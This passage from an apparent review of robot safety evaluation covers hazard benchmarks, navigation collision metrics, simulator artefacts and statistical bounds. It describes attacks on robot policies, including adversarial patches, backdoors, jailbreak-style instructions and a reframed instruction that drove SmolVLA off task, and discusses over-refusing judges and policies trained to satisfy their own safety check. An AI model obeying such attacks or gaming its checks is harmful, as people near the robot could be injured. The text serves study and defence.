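That conclusion holds for accidents, but it fails when the instruction itself is the hazard. Handing a baby a knife takes the same movement as handing it a toy. Limits on force or clearance can't distinguish the two, because the danger lies in the object. Recognising this danger from context requires semantic safety, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier generation of its robot models, describes as a matter of innumerable commonsense constraints. There are too many of these constraints to list as rules.

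*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on pairs of scenes that have the same layout and call for the same skill but differ in whether the task is dangerous. In one pair, the robot is asked to put a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a hob in the dangerous one. The dangerous instructions are plain requests, not wording that an attacker has optimised. The benchmark has 51 risk scenarios, covering fire, electricity, chemicals, food, privacy, property and injury. The main experiments use ten pairs.

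A robot may fail at a dangerous task only because it is clumsy, so HazardArena records three events in each rollout. An *attempt* occurs when the hand comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. A *commit* occurs when the hand or the object reaches a position where harm is imminent, such as when a plug is lined up with a socket. *Success* occurs when the harm happens. A policy that detects the danger should stop before the commit.

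Chen and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 recordings of only the harmless tasks. They trained copies on the same recordings plus 1,000 more in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches, and withdraws. The table gives percentages of rollouts. The real-arm rows cover five families of tasks, with 100 trials per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of the baby.

| Policy | Training | Harmless task completed | Dangerous task completed | Dangerous task, commit |
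|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Harmless tasks only | 25 | 22 | 44 |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| π0 | Harmless tasks only | 36 | 33 | 61 |
| π0 | With refusals | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| π0, real arm | Harmless tasks only | 46.0 | 39.6 | – |
| π0, real arm | With refusals | 47.4 | 0.4 | – |

Without refusal training, the policies carried out dangerous instructions nearly as often as harmless ones. On the real arm, π0 completed the dangerous handover to the baby in 82% of trials and the harmless one in 89%. Success on the dangerous tasks also rose during training, although training included no dangerous instructions. Greater skill helps a robot avoid a hot hob while doing other tasks, but also helps it put a power bank on the hob when instructed to.

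These results are not very surprising, since the policies were never trained on examples of a robot declining a task. The commit rate, the share of rollouts that reach the point of imminent harm, is more informative. π0 completed 33% of the dangerous rollouts but committed in 61%, so a slip or missed grasp prevented the harm in almost half of the rollouts where it committed. Judging policies by completion alone can reverse a comparison. With the electrical socket, NORA completed the task slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed far more often (62% against 46%). A commit isn't always a near miss, though, because an empty hand that reaches the socket also counts.

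The refusal training worked well, but the refusal recordings seem to cover the same kinds of hazard as the test. A robot that learned to withdraw whenever the instruction mentions a socket would score just as well on the test, and it might still put a metal bowl in the microwave if no recording covered that hazard. Chen and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts in simulation, where the remaining failures clustered in pairs with very similar wording and appearance, including the handover to a baby. On the real arm, however, the retrained policy completed none of the dangerous handovers.

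### Why a harmless twin is needed

*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless instruction. A test with only dangerous instructions can't detect it. LIBERO-Safety's fifth suite scores its two reasoning models by the percentage of dangerous instructions they refuse. Each percentage is based on 50 answers about five tasks.

| Model | Openly malicious request | Physical hazard to foresee | Subtle trap |
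|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 56 | 72 | 36 |

Cui and colleagues take RynnBrain-CoP's higher average as evidence that explicit reasoning is essential for semantic safety. But a program that refused every instruction would have a refusal rate of 100%, and the main results include no harmless instructions that would reveal indiscriminate refusal. RynnBrain-CoP may reason better about hazards, or it may just be more likely to refuse complicated requests.

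HazardArena has an example of this failure. Chen and colleagues added a separate vision-language model as a judge, which could replace the policy's action with an instruction to hold still. When the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, saw only the image, it flagged every dangerous scene and every harmless twin. Testing it on the dangerous scenes alone would have made it look perfect.

The larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, given both image and instruction, caught 83% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. It caught every fire hazard but also flagged a third of the harmless tasks in that category, and it missed every case in which the robot threw away something valuable.

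A false alarm rate of 14% is worse in a home than in a benchmark where dangerous instructions are common. If one instruction in 1,000 were dangerous, this judge would block about 138 harmless requests per 1,000 and, on average, less than one dangerous request, so most owners would switch it off.

The harmless twin also guards against the opposite mistake of crediting a policy for refusing something it couldn't do. If a robot never plugs anything into the socket but never manages the harmless slot either, its record isn't evidence about its judgement. In the table of results, refusal training left success on the harmless tasks unchanged, so there was no sign of widespread over-refusal. But success rates were only 25% to 36%, so the policy could have refused a few harmless requests that it would have failed anyway. Comparing how often it attempts the harmless tasks before and after refusal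 training would be a more sensitive test.

### Why a correct answer doesn't stop the arm

The best-known tests of semantic safety for robots are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, and the first two versions consist of questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which includes scenarios drawn from hospital injury reports. The score is the share of yes-or-no safety judgements that match people's (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90% on the injury questions, compared with about 50% for guessing.

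Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the questions harder in ASIMOV-2.0. One part asks about the risk and severity of injuries, and another uses generated video to test whether a model notices a danger as it develops. A third gives the model a particular robot's limits, such as how much it can lift, and checks whether its answers stay within them. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model broke at least 30% of these constraints, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figure applies to the models of 2025.

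The latest version is ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 30 July 2026 together with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests whether the reasoning model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands and flags impossible tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that the newest reasoning model is significantly better at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. The Google DeepMind model card repeats the claim about safety instructions and refers to a separate technical report for the agentic results.

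A robot needs good answers to safety questions to refuse for the right reason, but good answers don't guarantee that it will refuse. The model that answers may not be the one that controls the arm. π0, for example, outputs movements and has no built-in step for checking whether a task is acceptable, so another model's correct answers about sockets have no effect on it unless someone connects the two.

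Combining knowledge of hazards with control of movement in one model may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on actions can suppress or bypass a vision-language model's knowledge of danger. They point out that the judge identified every electrical hazard, while the policies went ahead with the hazardous tasks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the judge was a separate and much larger model, and the policies may never have had that knowledge.

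A written question also makes a hazard easier to recognize by naming it. A model asked about a hot cup of coffee and a child doesn't have to notice the steam or see the child come in. Qwen3-VL-32B caught 92% of HazardArena's dangerous cases from the text alone but only 24% from the image alone. That comparison slightly exaggerates how poorly the model recognizes hazards in images, since an image without an instruction often can't show what the robot is about to do. But a robot told to put the cup down "over there" must rely mostly on the image.

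A refusal can also come too late. HazardArena's judge gives a verdict at the start of the task and updates it about every 20 steps, so a child who reaches for the cup between verdicts may touch it before the next one. Even a timely refusal has to result in a safe movement. Holding still, though sensible before the robot has picked anything up, is a poor response when it is holding a full kettle over somebody's lap.

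The Next Web reports DeepMind's claim that its newest reasoning model is better at stopping the robot when a person comes close and waiting until the area is clear. This is much more useful to a buyer than a question-answering score. A proper test would run the reasoning model together with the policy that moves the robot, in pairs of scenes where one is dangerous and the other harmless. It would count how often the arm stops before committing to the action in the dangerous scene and still finishes the job in the harmless one.

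## Safety tests for navigation

A robot that fetches something from another room has to get through doorways and around people, so much of the harm it can do comes from collisions. The standard navigation score measures only whether the robot arrived and how direct its route was, not whether it hit anything.

### Success weighted by path length

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed *success weighted by path length* (SPL) as a common measure for a field whose research groups were using incompatible ones. The robot starts somewhere in a building and must reach a point, an object or a kind of room. It has to signal that it has finished, so passing the goal by luck doesn't count. The rollout succeeds if the robot is then close enough to the goal, by default within twice its own width, measured along a route it could travel and not through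 a wall. The score is

$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \times \min\left(1,\; \ell_i / p_i\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the length of the route the robot took.

Suppose the shortest route is 10 metres long and brushes past a person standing in a corridor. A robot that takes it gets an SPL of 10/10 = 1.0, while one that makes a detour of 12 metres gets 10/12, or about 0.83. Over many such trips, the first robot could fail one time in ten and still have the higher average SPL, at 0.90.

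Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting contacts with obstacles, but only as an auxiliary measure. Most later criticism of SPL concerned other problems. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL ignores turning on the spot and is stricter on short routes than on long ones. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) objects that SPL rewards tight turns around obstacles even where a wider curve would be faster. That objection is about efficiency, but tight turns also leave less room for error. *FLUX* (2026) addresses safety more directly, noting that the shortest path among moving people is often unsafe.

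SPL is still the norm. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) lists SPL and success rate as the standard measures for object-finding tasks, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls SPL a key metric for robots that follow written directions.

### Collisions, clearance and personal space

Research on *social navigation*, or how robots should move among people, measures harm and discomfort more directly. The simplest measure is the collision rate, the share of rollouts that include a collision. *SONG* (2026), a simulation platform, reports separate collision rates for obstacles and people. It also reports clearance, the shortest distance between the robot and a person during a rollout.

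Other measures record how long the robot stayed too close to people. They draw on Edward Hall's theory of proxemics, which divides the space around a person into intimate, personal, social and public zones. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for real robots, reports the percentage of time the robot spends in each zone. It also reports a score called social work, based on a model in which people and robots repel one another at close range.

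Keeping the required distance from people is only part of moving politely. A robot may keep that distance from two people in conversation and still cut between them.

The papers also differ on how near a robot can come to a person before it counts as too close. The table covers four benchmarks or competitions, then three papers that present navigation methods: FLUX, *SocialNav-Map* (2025) and *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026). *HA-VLN 2.0* (2025) tests robots that follow written directions among moving people, and *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (2025) describes the RoboSense competition.

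| Source | Collisions | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| *SONG* | Separate rates for obstacles and people | 0.5 m |
| *RESONATE* | No separate rate | Time in four zones |
| *HA-VLN 2.0* | Rates near people; success requires zero collisions | 1 m |
| RoboSense social navigation track | Rate for people | 0.5 m |
| *FLUX* | Number of approaches within 0.45 m | 1.2 m |
| *SocialNav-Map* | Rate for people | 1.0 m |
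| *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation* | Rate for people | 0.25 m and 0.45 m |

Navigation tests differ in how close a robot may pass to a person. A robot that passes someone at 0.7 metres respects personal space in SONG but violates it in SocialNav-Map, and FLUX counts a pass at 0.4 metres as a collision even if the robot touches nobody. Even tests with the same limit may measure the distance between different points. SocialNav-Map justifies its 1.0-metre limit by the radii of the robot (0.25 metres) and the person (0.3 metres), so it seems to measure between their centres. At that limit, the gap between their bodies would be only 0.45 metres.

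Average distances also depend on which rollouts are included. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation* averages its distances over successful rollouts only, because failed ones are often short and end abruptly. RESONATE averages its social measures over all rollouts. If a robot bumps into somebody in three rollouts out of ten and its closest distance to anyone is 1 metre in each of the others, its average clearance is 1.0 metre over successful rollouts and 0.7 metres over all rollouts. Averaging over successful rollouts is reasonable as long as the collision rate is reported too, as it is in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation*.

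### How a competition scored collisions

The RoboSense Challenge at IROS 2025, a robotics conference, had a track for social navigation. According to *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception*, the top entry reached its goal in 66.0% of rollouts and collided with a person in 32.4%. The ranking used

$$\text{Total} = 0.4\,SR + 0.3\,SPL + 0.3\,PSC$$

where $SR$ is the success rate and $PSC$ is the share of time steps in which the robot stayed at least half a metre from everyone.

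The formula has no term for collisions because, according to the paper, they already lower the success rate and the personal-space score. The claim about the success rate looks right. For the entries ranked first, ninth and eleventh, the success and collision rates add up to between 97% and 98%, so nearly every failure was probably a collision. But this means the formula penalises running into a person about as much as getting lost.

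The personal-space score hardly reflected the collisions. All three entries scored about 86%, and the eleventh-ranked one scored highest of the three despite colliding in 37.0% of rollouts. The score measures time, and a collision takes up very little of a rollout, so it barely changes the score. SocialNav-Map's combined score includes the collision rate as a separate term worth a fifth of the total. HA-VLN 2.0 goes further and counts any rollout with a collision as a failure.

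### Faulty sensors and changed instructions

Perturbation tests for navigation go back at least to *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021). *RobustNav* corrupted either the camera images or the robot's movement, and found that some standard policies did much worse or failed. Training on altered images recovered only part of the lost performance.

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer policies in simulated homes, three that follow written directions and four that search for an object. The benchmark has eight camera faults, such as blur and a dirty lens, four depth-sensor faults, and five kinds of changed instruction. It represents disturbances to the robot's movement, such as wheel slip, only through their effect on the image.

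The results depend heavily on which sensor fails. VLFM, a policy that searches for objects, kept an average of 94% of its normal success rate under the camera faults, the best result of the seven policies, but random noise in the depth readings cut its success rate from 50% to zero. Another policy, L3MVN, also succeeded in 50% of normal rollouts, but in 2% with depth noise, 25% with missing readings, 34% with false echoes and 51% with coarsely rounded readings. Its average retention ratio over these four faults is 56%, which doesn't show that it nearly always failed with depth noise and was unharmed by coarse rounding.

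Rewriting the directions in a formal or professional style also lowered ETPNav's success rate by 37 to 40 percentage points. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of rollouts with American English directions, but in 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which had been trained on several languages, stayed between 54% and 60%.

Some of these losses are easy to reduce. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of ETPNav on faulty images and depth readings and used it to teach a second copy. The second copy kept 93% of its success under camera faults and 85% under depth faults. Using a language model to rewrite unusual instructions raised the retention ratio by 0.14 to 0.32, depending on the policy.

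They also ran two policies on a real robot in a laboratory. ETPNav reached the goal in 25 steps normally and in 50 with a dark, noisy image, while Uni-NaVid failed with that image. The results appear to come from single runs, so they show that the faults can affect a real robot but not how often they do.

NavTrust measures only success and SPL, although its subtitle describes it as a benchmark for trustworthiness. This is a particular weakness in the depth tests, since robots use depth to avoid collisions. The missing readings in these tests imitate the effect of glass on a depth sensor, but a robot that stops at a glass door and one that drives into it would both count as failures.

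### Attacks on navigation

*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) divides attacks into two groups. Physical attacks change what the sensors receive, through printed patches, objects with computed textures, lasers or electromagnetic interference with the camera. Model-based attacks target the program. They include backdoors, instructions worded to get around a language model's safety rules, and tampered updates that one household sends to a model many households train together.

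Most of the defences that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey counter a particular attack. Software can find an adversarial patch and remove it from the image, or the robot can move and look again from another angle. A separate language model can screen instructions. Many of the studies in the survey concern cars, person detectors or robot arms, and they acknowledge that research on attacks against navigating robots is limited.

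Their treatment of scoring is less convincing. They describe safety as the ability to withstand perturbations, and give formulas for four measures: success, SPL, a version of SPL that counts actions instead of metres, and the share of sub-goals met. They write that a safe system should score as high as possible on all four. But a robot can brush past a person on every trip and still have a perfect SPL. These measures test robustness, and a safety evaluation would also need at least a collision rate.

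One attack in the survey is designed to work on a real object. *Towards Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024), by Chen, Tu and colleagues, attaches a patch to an object in the building and computes the patch's colours and opacity with full knowledge of the policy. According to Wang and colleagues, the method optimises the patch over several viewpoints. This is necessary because a navigating robot sees the same object from many distances and angles, whereas in manipulation the main camera is often fixed above a table.

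*AdvNav* (2026) tests an attacker who doesn't have the policy's weights and adjusts the attack by watching how far the robot strays from its route and how its individual actions change. The attacker alters the camera images throughout the trip, which requires more access than putting a sticker on a wall. On a standard set of written directions, the attack succeeded 49.7% of the time against HAMT, a policy built for this task, and 66.0% and 87.3% of the time against two versions of MapGPT, which uses a general vision-language model to choose the route. These figures measure disruption of the route, which doesn't necessarily cause injury.

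### Route decisions without a robot

General models may also be asked to choose routes, and Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, tested how well they do this. They used six tasks:

- drawing a path on a map made of text symbols
- doing the same when some cells of the map are unknown
- saying which way a camera turned, from five photographs
- choosing the missing photograph in such a sequence
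- working out which way a person faces after a series of turns
- choosing a way out of a burning building

GPT-5 drew a valid path every time on the three complete maps. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so every time on the easy map but never on the other two. Twelve models scored only 37% to 64% at judging whether the camera turned left or right, a task where guessing would score about 50%.

On one map, the goal could be reached only through an unknown cell. GPT-5 succeeded in 93% of attempts on this map. Han and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it gave a path through the unknown cell or stated that no path exists if unknown cells are blocked. This is a fair test of logic, but it doesn't reward caution, and a robot in a real building would be better off checking whether the unknown area contains a hazard such as a staircase.

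In the harder version of the fire scenario, the prompt mentions that important thesis materials are in the lab. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67% of attempts, a professor's office in 32% and a server room in 1%. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the exit. Han and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't always safer.

This is only one example in support of that conclusion. Each model received the same prompt 100 times, so the reported range of 57% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash describes how consistently it answers this prompt, not how it would handle fires in general. The map results have the same limitation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the easy map (66%) than on the normal one (93%), so quirks of individual maps probably matter a lot. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may not apply to current ones.

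No robot or simulator carried out any of these choices. If a drawn path cuts through a wall, the robot's obstacle avoidance could still prevent a collision, and a robot could notice its mistake after a few metres and turn back. Conversely, a robot that correctly heads for the exit could knock someone over on the way. Han and colleagues call for tests in interactive or real navigation. Without such tests, the results are evidence about a planning component and can't be used to estimate a rate of harm.

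### Counting violations in Safety-CHORES

Safety-CHORES lets a robot act on its decisions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built it in the household simulator AI2-THOR, using 150,000 computer-generated homes. A wheeled robot with an arm must find an object, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or do both. *ShieldVLA*, which reuses the environment, specifies a Stretch robot with two cameras and 20 possible actions, six of which move the base.

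The environment checks for five kinds of hazard:

- **Corners.** The robot gets stuck or repeatedly collides in a tight space.
- **Blind spots.** It hits something that it saw earlier but that is now out of view.
- **Fragile collections.** It damages or displaces fragile objects near the one it is handling.
- **Critical points.** It makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
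- **Dangerous equipment.** It touches something like a lit stove or exposed wiring.

As in VLA-Arena, violations add up to a total cost for the rollout. Each of the five rules adds 1 at every step where the robot breaks it, so a robot that drives into the same corner for 30 steps can have a cost of 30.

Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a policy trained on demonstrations. FLaRe trains SPOC further by rewarding success. Their method, ISA, also penalises violations and increases the penalty's weight whenever the average cost exceeds a set limit. The table gives success rates in percent, then the average cost per rollout.

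| Policy | Find an object | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0 / 13.5 | 86.0 / 10.3 | 14.0 / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2 / 12.4 | 91.2 / 7.1 | 60.5 / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0 / 4.8 | 91.8 / 7.5 | 45.0 / 18.2 |
| ISA | 86.5 / 1.9 | 92.8 / 0.4 | 63.7 / 8.1 |

Training for success alone nearly doubled SPOC's success rate at finding objects and barely changed its cost. On the combined task, it raised success from 14.0% to 60.5% but tripled the cost. ISA cut the cost sharply without losing success. (Another table in the paper gives its cost on the combined task as 9.0, which makes little difference.)

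ISA's rate of safety violations is low only relative to FLaRe's. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's violations, and ISA met it but still averaged almost two per object search. Few households would accept that rate if every violation were a hard collision.

The cost doesn't measure how severe each collision is. Touching a lit stove adds as much to it as grazing a door frame. Zhang and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity, because severity depends on the setting. Corners and blind spots account for more than 90% of the cost for SPOC, FLaRe and ISA, so it mostly counts bumps into walls and furniture.

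The most informative experiment combines a perturbation test with the safety count. Replacing words in the instructions with synonyms reduced FLaRe's success from 82.2% to 57.0% and more than tripled its safety cost, to 41.5. ISA's success fell from 86.5% to 74.9%, but its cost rose only from 1.9 to 2.5. In scenes where success was almost impossible, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 and ISA's was 2.2. A robot that fails at its task can evidently do much more damage than usual or hardly any more, and success rate doesn't measure this difference.

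Zhang and colleagues overstate some of their findings. They describe ISA's safety as largely decoupled from its success because the correlation between cost and success wasn't significant at the 1% level. But the p-value was 0.014, which is significant at the more common 5% level. They also call the effect of changing colours, lighting and materials limited, but changing all three raised ISA's cost at finding objects from 1.9 to 3.2. They tested only picking up objects on real hardware, so the navigation results come entirely from simulation.

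### Contact and moving people

Much of the difficulty in scoring an arm is deciding which contacts are harmful, because an arm has to press, pull and grip. SafeVLA-Bench uses task tags and a force limit for this. A robot that is only travelling rarely needs to touch anything except the floor, so contact is nearly always a fault and a simple count of contacts is a useful safety measure. There are exceptions, such as a door that the robot has to push open.

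Gentle touches and crashes count equally in a collision rate. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) tests its policies at top speeds from 0.2 to 2.0 metres per second. The same robot has 100 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed, so a collision rate is much more useful when reported with the impact speed.

Unlike stationary objects such as plates, people can walk into a robot that has already stopped. The same paper therefore reports active collisions, which the robot causes, separately from passive ones, in which the person runs into the robot. Standing still keeps a robot arm within its force and distance limits, but a mobile robot that stops in a dark corridor can trip somebody.

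In that paper's evaluation, the simulated people can see the robot and react to it, as real people would. Some presumably step aside and prevent collisions that the policy would otherwise have caused. The same policy would probably hit more people in a simulator where they don't notice the robot, so a collision rate is hard to interpret without a description of how the simulated people behave.

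## How far the scores can be trusted

A robot's collision rate is lower when simulated pedestrians step aside for it, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether they did. Safety scores for robot arms can also be wrong for reasons that readers can't see in the score, such as how the simulator computes impact forces.

### Contact forces in a simulator

LIBERO and RoboCasa365 both run on a physics engine called MuJoCo, which advances time in small steps and works out the contact forces once per step. A real knock between two hard objects can be over in a few thousandths of a second, and its average force depends on how long it lasts:

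$$F = \frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t}$$

Suppose a gripper with an effective mass $m$ of 1 kilogram hits a shelf at half a metre per second and stops. If the stop takes 2 milliseconds, the average force is 250 newtons, which exceeds SafeVLA-Bench's 200-newton limit. If the same stop takes 5 milliseconds, the average force is 100 newtons and the rollout passes. How long a simulated stop lasts depends partly on the simulator's time step and on how soft its programmers made the surfaces.

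Fan and colleagues acknowledge that MuJoCo smooths brief impacts and that the peak forces are partly artefacts of the engine. Smoothing makes simulated robots look gentler than they are, but other errors can make them look rougher. Of their 22,500 rollouts, 17 broke a limit at the very first recorded step, before the robot could have hit anything. Twelve of these began from the same LIBERO starting state, which had a contact force above 200 newtons, perhaps because two objects overlapped slightly. These 17 rollouts hardly affect the averages, but they show that a large simulated force doesn't always mean an impact.

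LIBERO's force results are the most vulnerable to such errors, because the typical violation there lasted a single control step. When Fan and colleagues ignored single-step violations, the ranking of policies by safety rate still resembled the original (Kendall's tau of 0.72). But across all suites and scores, the top policy stayed the same in only 7 of 15 comparisons. Results on displaced objects should be more reliable, because a plate that has slid 5 centimetres has moved regardless of the peak force. The simulated friction still affects how far it slides, though.

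### A small test on a real arm

Fan and colleagues also ran a pilot on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, on 200 demonstrations recorded on the same arm, then had it try ten times to put each of four packaged items, such as butter, into a box. The arm has no calibrated force sensors, so they couldn't check any of the simulated forces. One of the researchers checked the videos for two of the benchmark's eight kinds of violation: another object visibly moving, and the package sliding in the gripper or falling before the intended release.

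SmolVLA succeeded in 26 of the 40 rollouts, but 4 of those successes were unsafe. In all four, the package slipped or fell early but still ended up in the box.

The observed rate is therefore 15.4%, but 26 successes are a small sample. The *Wilson interval* gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of successes and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

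$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 4 out of 26, this gives roughly 6% to 34%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable for small samples and rates near zero. With no violations, its interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the robot is perfectly safe even if it was tested on only a few rollouts.

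The pilot is good evidence that unsafe successes happen on real hardware, not just in simulation. It's too small to show whether about one success in sixteen or one in three is unsafe, or whether one policy is safer than another. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for disagreement about how to judge the videos. If a second person had disagreed about two of them, the count could have been 2 or 6 instead of 4.

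On LIBERO, 16% of SmolVLA's successes were unsafe, almost the same share as on the real arm, but this is probably a coincidence. None of the 18 policies broke the slip limit in any LIBERO rollout, whereas on the real arm the package slipped or fell in 6 of the 28 rollouts in which the robot lifted it. The robots, tasks and criteria differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, simulated grasps may hold too well, or the simulated check, which looks for a 2-centimetre slip while the gripper is touching the object, may miss sudden drops.

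### What a cheap check can establish

Even with perfect physics, an evaluation needs a way to judge whether a rollout was safe. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and group them by the source of the judgement: a person, a written rule, a separate trained model, or signals inside the robot's own policy or predictive model. They conclude that the easier a judgement is to obtain, the less we can learn about the task from a good score. For example, a policy's own confidence is easy to read, but it will stay high during a mistake that the policy doesn't detect.

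This trade-off usually holds, but it has exceptions. A rule that reads an object's exact position in a simulator is accurate and takes little effort to apply, while a person watching a video can't see how hard the gripper pressed. But the rule checks only the conditions its designers specified.

A high rate of agreement with people proves little when nearly all the answers are the same, as with GPT-5.1's coding of robot papers. Wan and colleagues therefore ask for false alarms and misses to be reported separately, along with the number of labelled rollouts each is based on.

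One of their examples is Provael, an open-source program that attacks policies in simulation and checks whether the robot enters an unsafe region. On the one policy tested, the check fired in two of fifty rollouts with no attack, or 4%. Suppose it also fires in 4% of the attacked rollouts where the attack had no effect. If the check misses nothing, the observed rate $a$, the false-alarm rate $f$ and the attack's real success rate $t$ are related by

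$$a = t + (1 - t)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

| Observed attack success | Corrected for 4% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 88% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 4% | 0% |

The correction barely matters for a strong attack, but it can eliminate the measured effect of a weak one. The 4% is uncertain (its Wilson interval is about 1% to 13%), so an observed attack success rate of 10% might reflect no effect.

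Calling these two rollouts false alarms assumes that a robot is safe whenever nobody attacks it. If the robot entered the unsafe region, the check was right and the policy is dangerous even without an attacker. Subtracting the 4% is still the right way to estimate what the attack added, but the resulting figure would understate how dangerous the robot is.

The developer's funding request for *Provael* includes more controls. A reframed instruction drove SmolVLA off its task in 44 of 50 rollouts, compared with 1 of 50 for a harmless rewording, none of 50 for nonsense text and 3 of 50 with no attack. The harmless rewording is the most useful control because it shows that changing the wording alone wasn't enough. According to the request, only 3 of the program's 15 families of attack have run against a real policy, so the number of attacks a tool lists is a poor guide to how much testing it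 has done.

Safety scores are also harder to trust when developers train a policy to satisfy the check that later scores it. Fan and colleagues used their safety verdicts to build 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe ones. Its safety rate on new starting states rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. But in almost all the unsafe successes among the training rollouts, the robot had moved another object by more than 5 millimetres, and the test used the same limit. The policy may have learned to leave other objects alone, or it may partly have learned to keep its pushes under 5 millimetres.

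Wan and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two, which is to score the policy before and after training with other checks that played no part in the training:

$$\frac{\text{gain according to the other checks}}{\text{gain according to the training check}}$$

For example, if people watching the videos found that the share of safe rollouts had risen by 2.9 points, the ratio would be 2.9/5.8, or 0.5, and they would have confirmed only half the reported gain.

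### What no violations in 200 rollouts means

A policy that breaks no limit in a test may still break one in use. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. The table starts with SafeVLA-Bench's sample sizes, 200 rollouts for a LIBERO suite and 900 for RoboCasa365, and shows what a clean result would allow for a robot that does 300 tasks a day.

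| Rollouts without a violation | Highest plausible rate | Violations in use, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 4 or 5 a day |
| 900 | 0.33% | 1 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 every 11 days |
| 3.3 million | 0.00009% | 1 every 10 years |

One knocked-over cup a day might be tolerable, but one burn or stabbing a day would not be, and 900 rollouts without an incident can't rule out that rate.

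The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. In 200 rollouts of LIBERO's spatial suite, the policy InternVLA-M1 never exceeded the force limit, so its violation rate there is probably below 1.5%. In the goal suite, which includes opening drawers, it exceeded the same limit in 21% of rollouts.

Even within one suite, the 200 rollouts aren't fully independent, because they are 20 attempts at each of ten tasks. If safety depended entirely on the task, the test would amount to ten observations, and finding no violations would be compatible with as many as 26% of similar tasks being unsafe. Missed violations also weaken the bound, and a check that catches only half of them doubles the upper limit on the violation rate for 200 rollouts from 1.5% to 3%.

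Running 3.3 million rollouts is more practical in simulation than on a real robot. In *Provael*, 400 simulated rollouts cost $12.29 in computing, so 3.3 million would cost about $100,000 at the same rate. A single real arm that took a minute per task would need more than six years of continuous operation. But the simulated rollouts would still have the simulator's errors, and repeating a few hundred scenes thousands of times adds little information about other scenes.

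Finding rare, severe harm usually requires a directed search. If one scene in 10,000 leads to an injury, 200 randomly chosen scenes have only a 2% chance of including such a scene, and 900 have a 9% chance. Goel and colleagues used a directed search with the shapes of USB plugs, but developers who need to know the rate of harm still need many more trials or records of ordinary use.

### Testing policies inside a video model

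Some scenes are too dangerous to set up with a real robot and too hard to build in an ordinary simulator. A scene with a human hand beside a block, for instance, would need a realistic hand. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried generating the robot's surroundings as video instead. They further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings.

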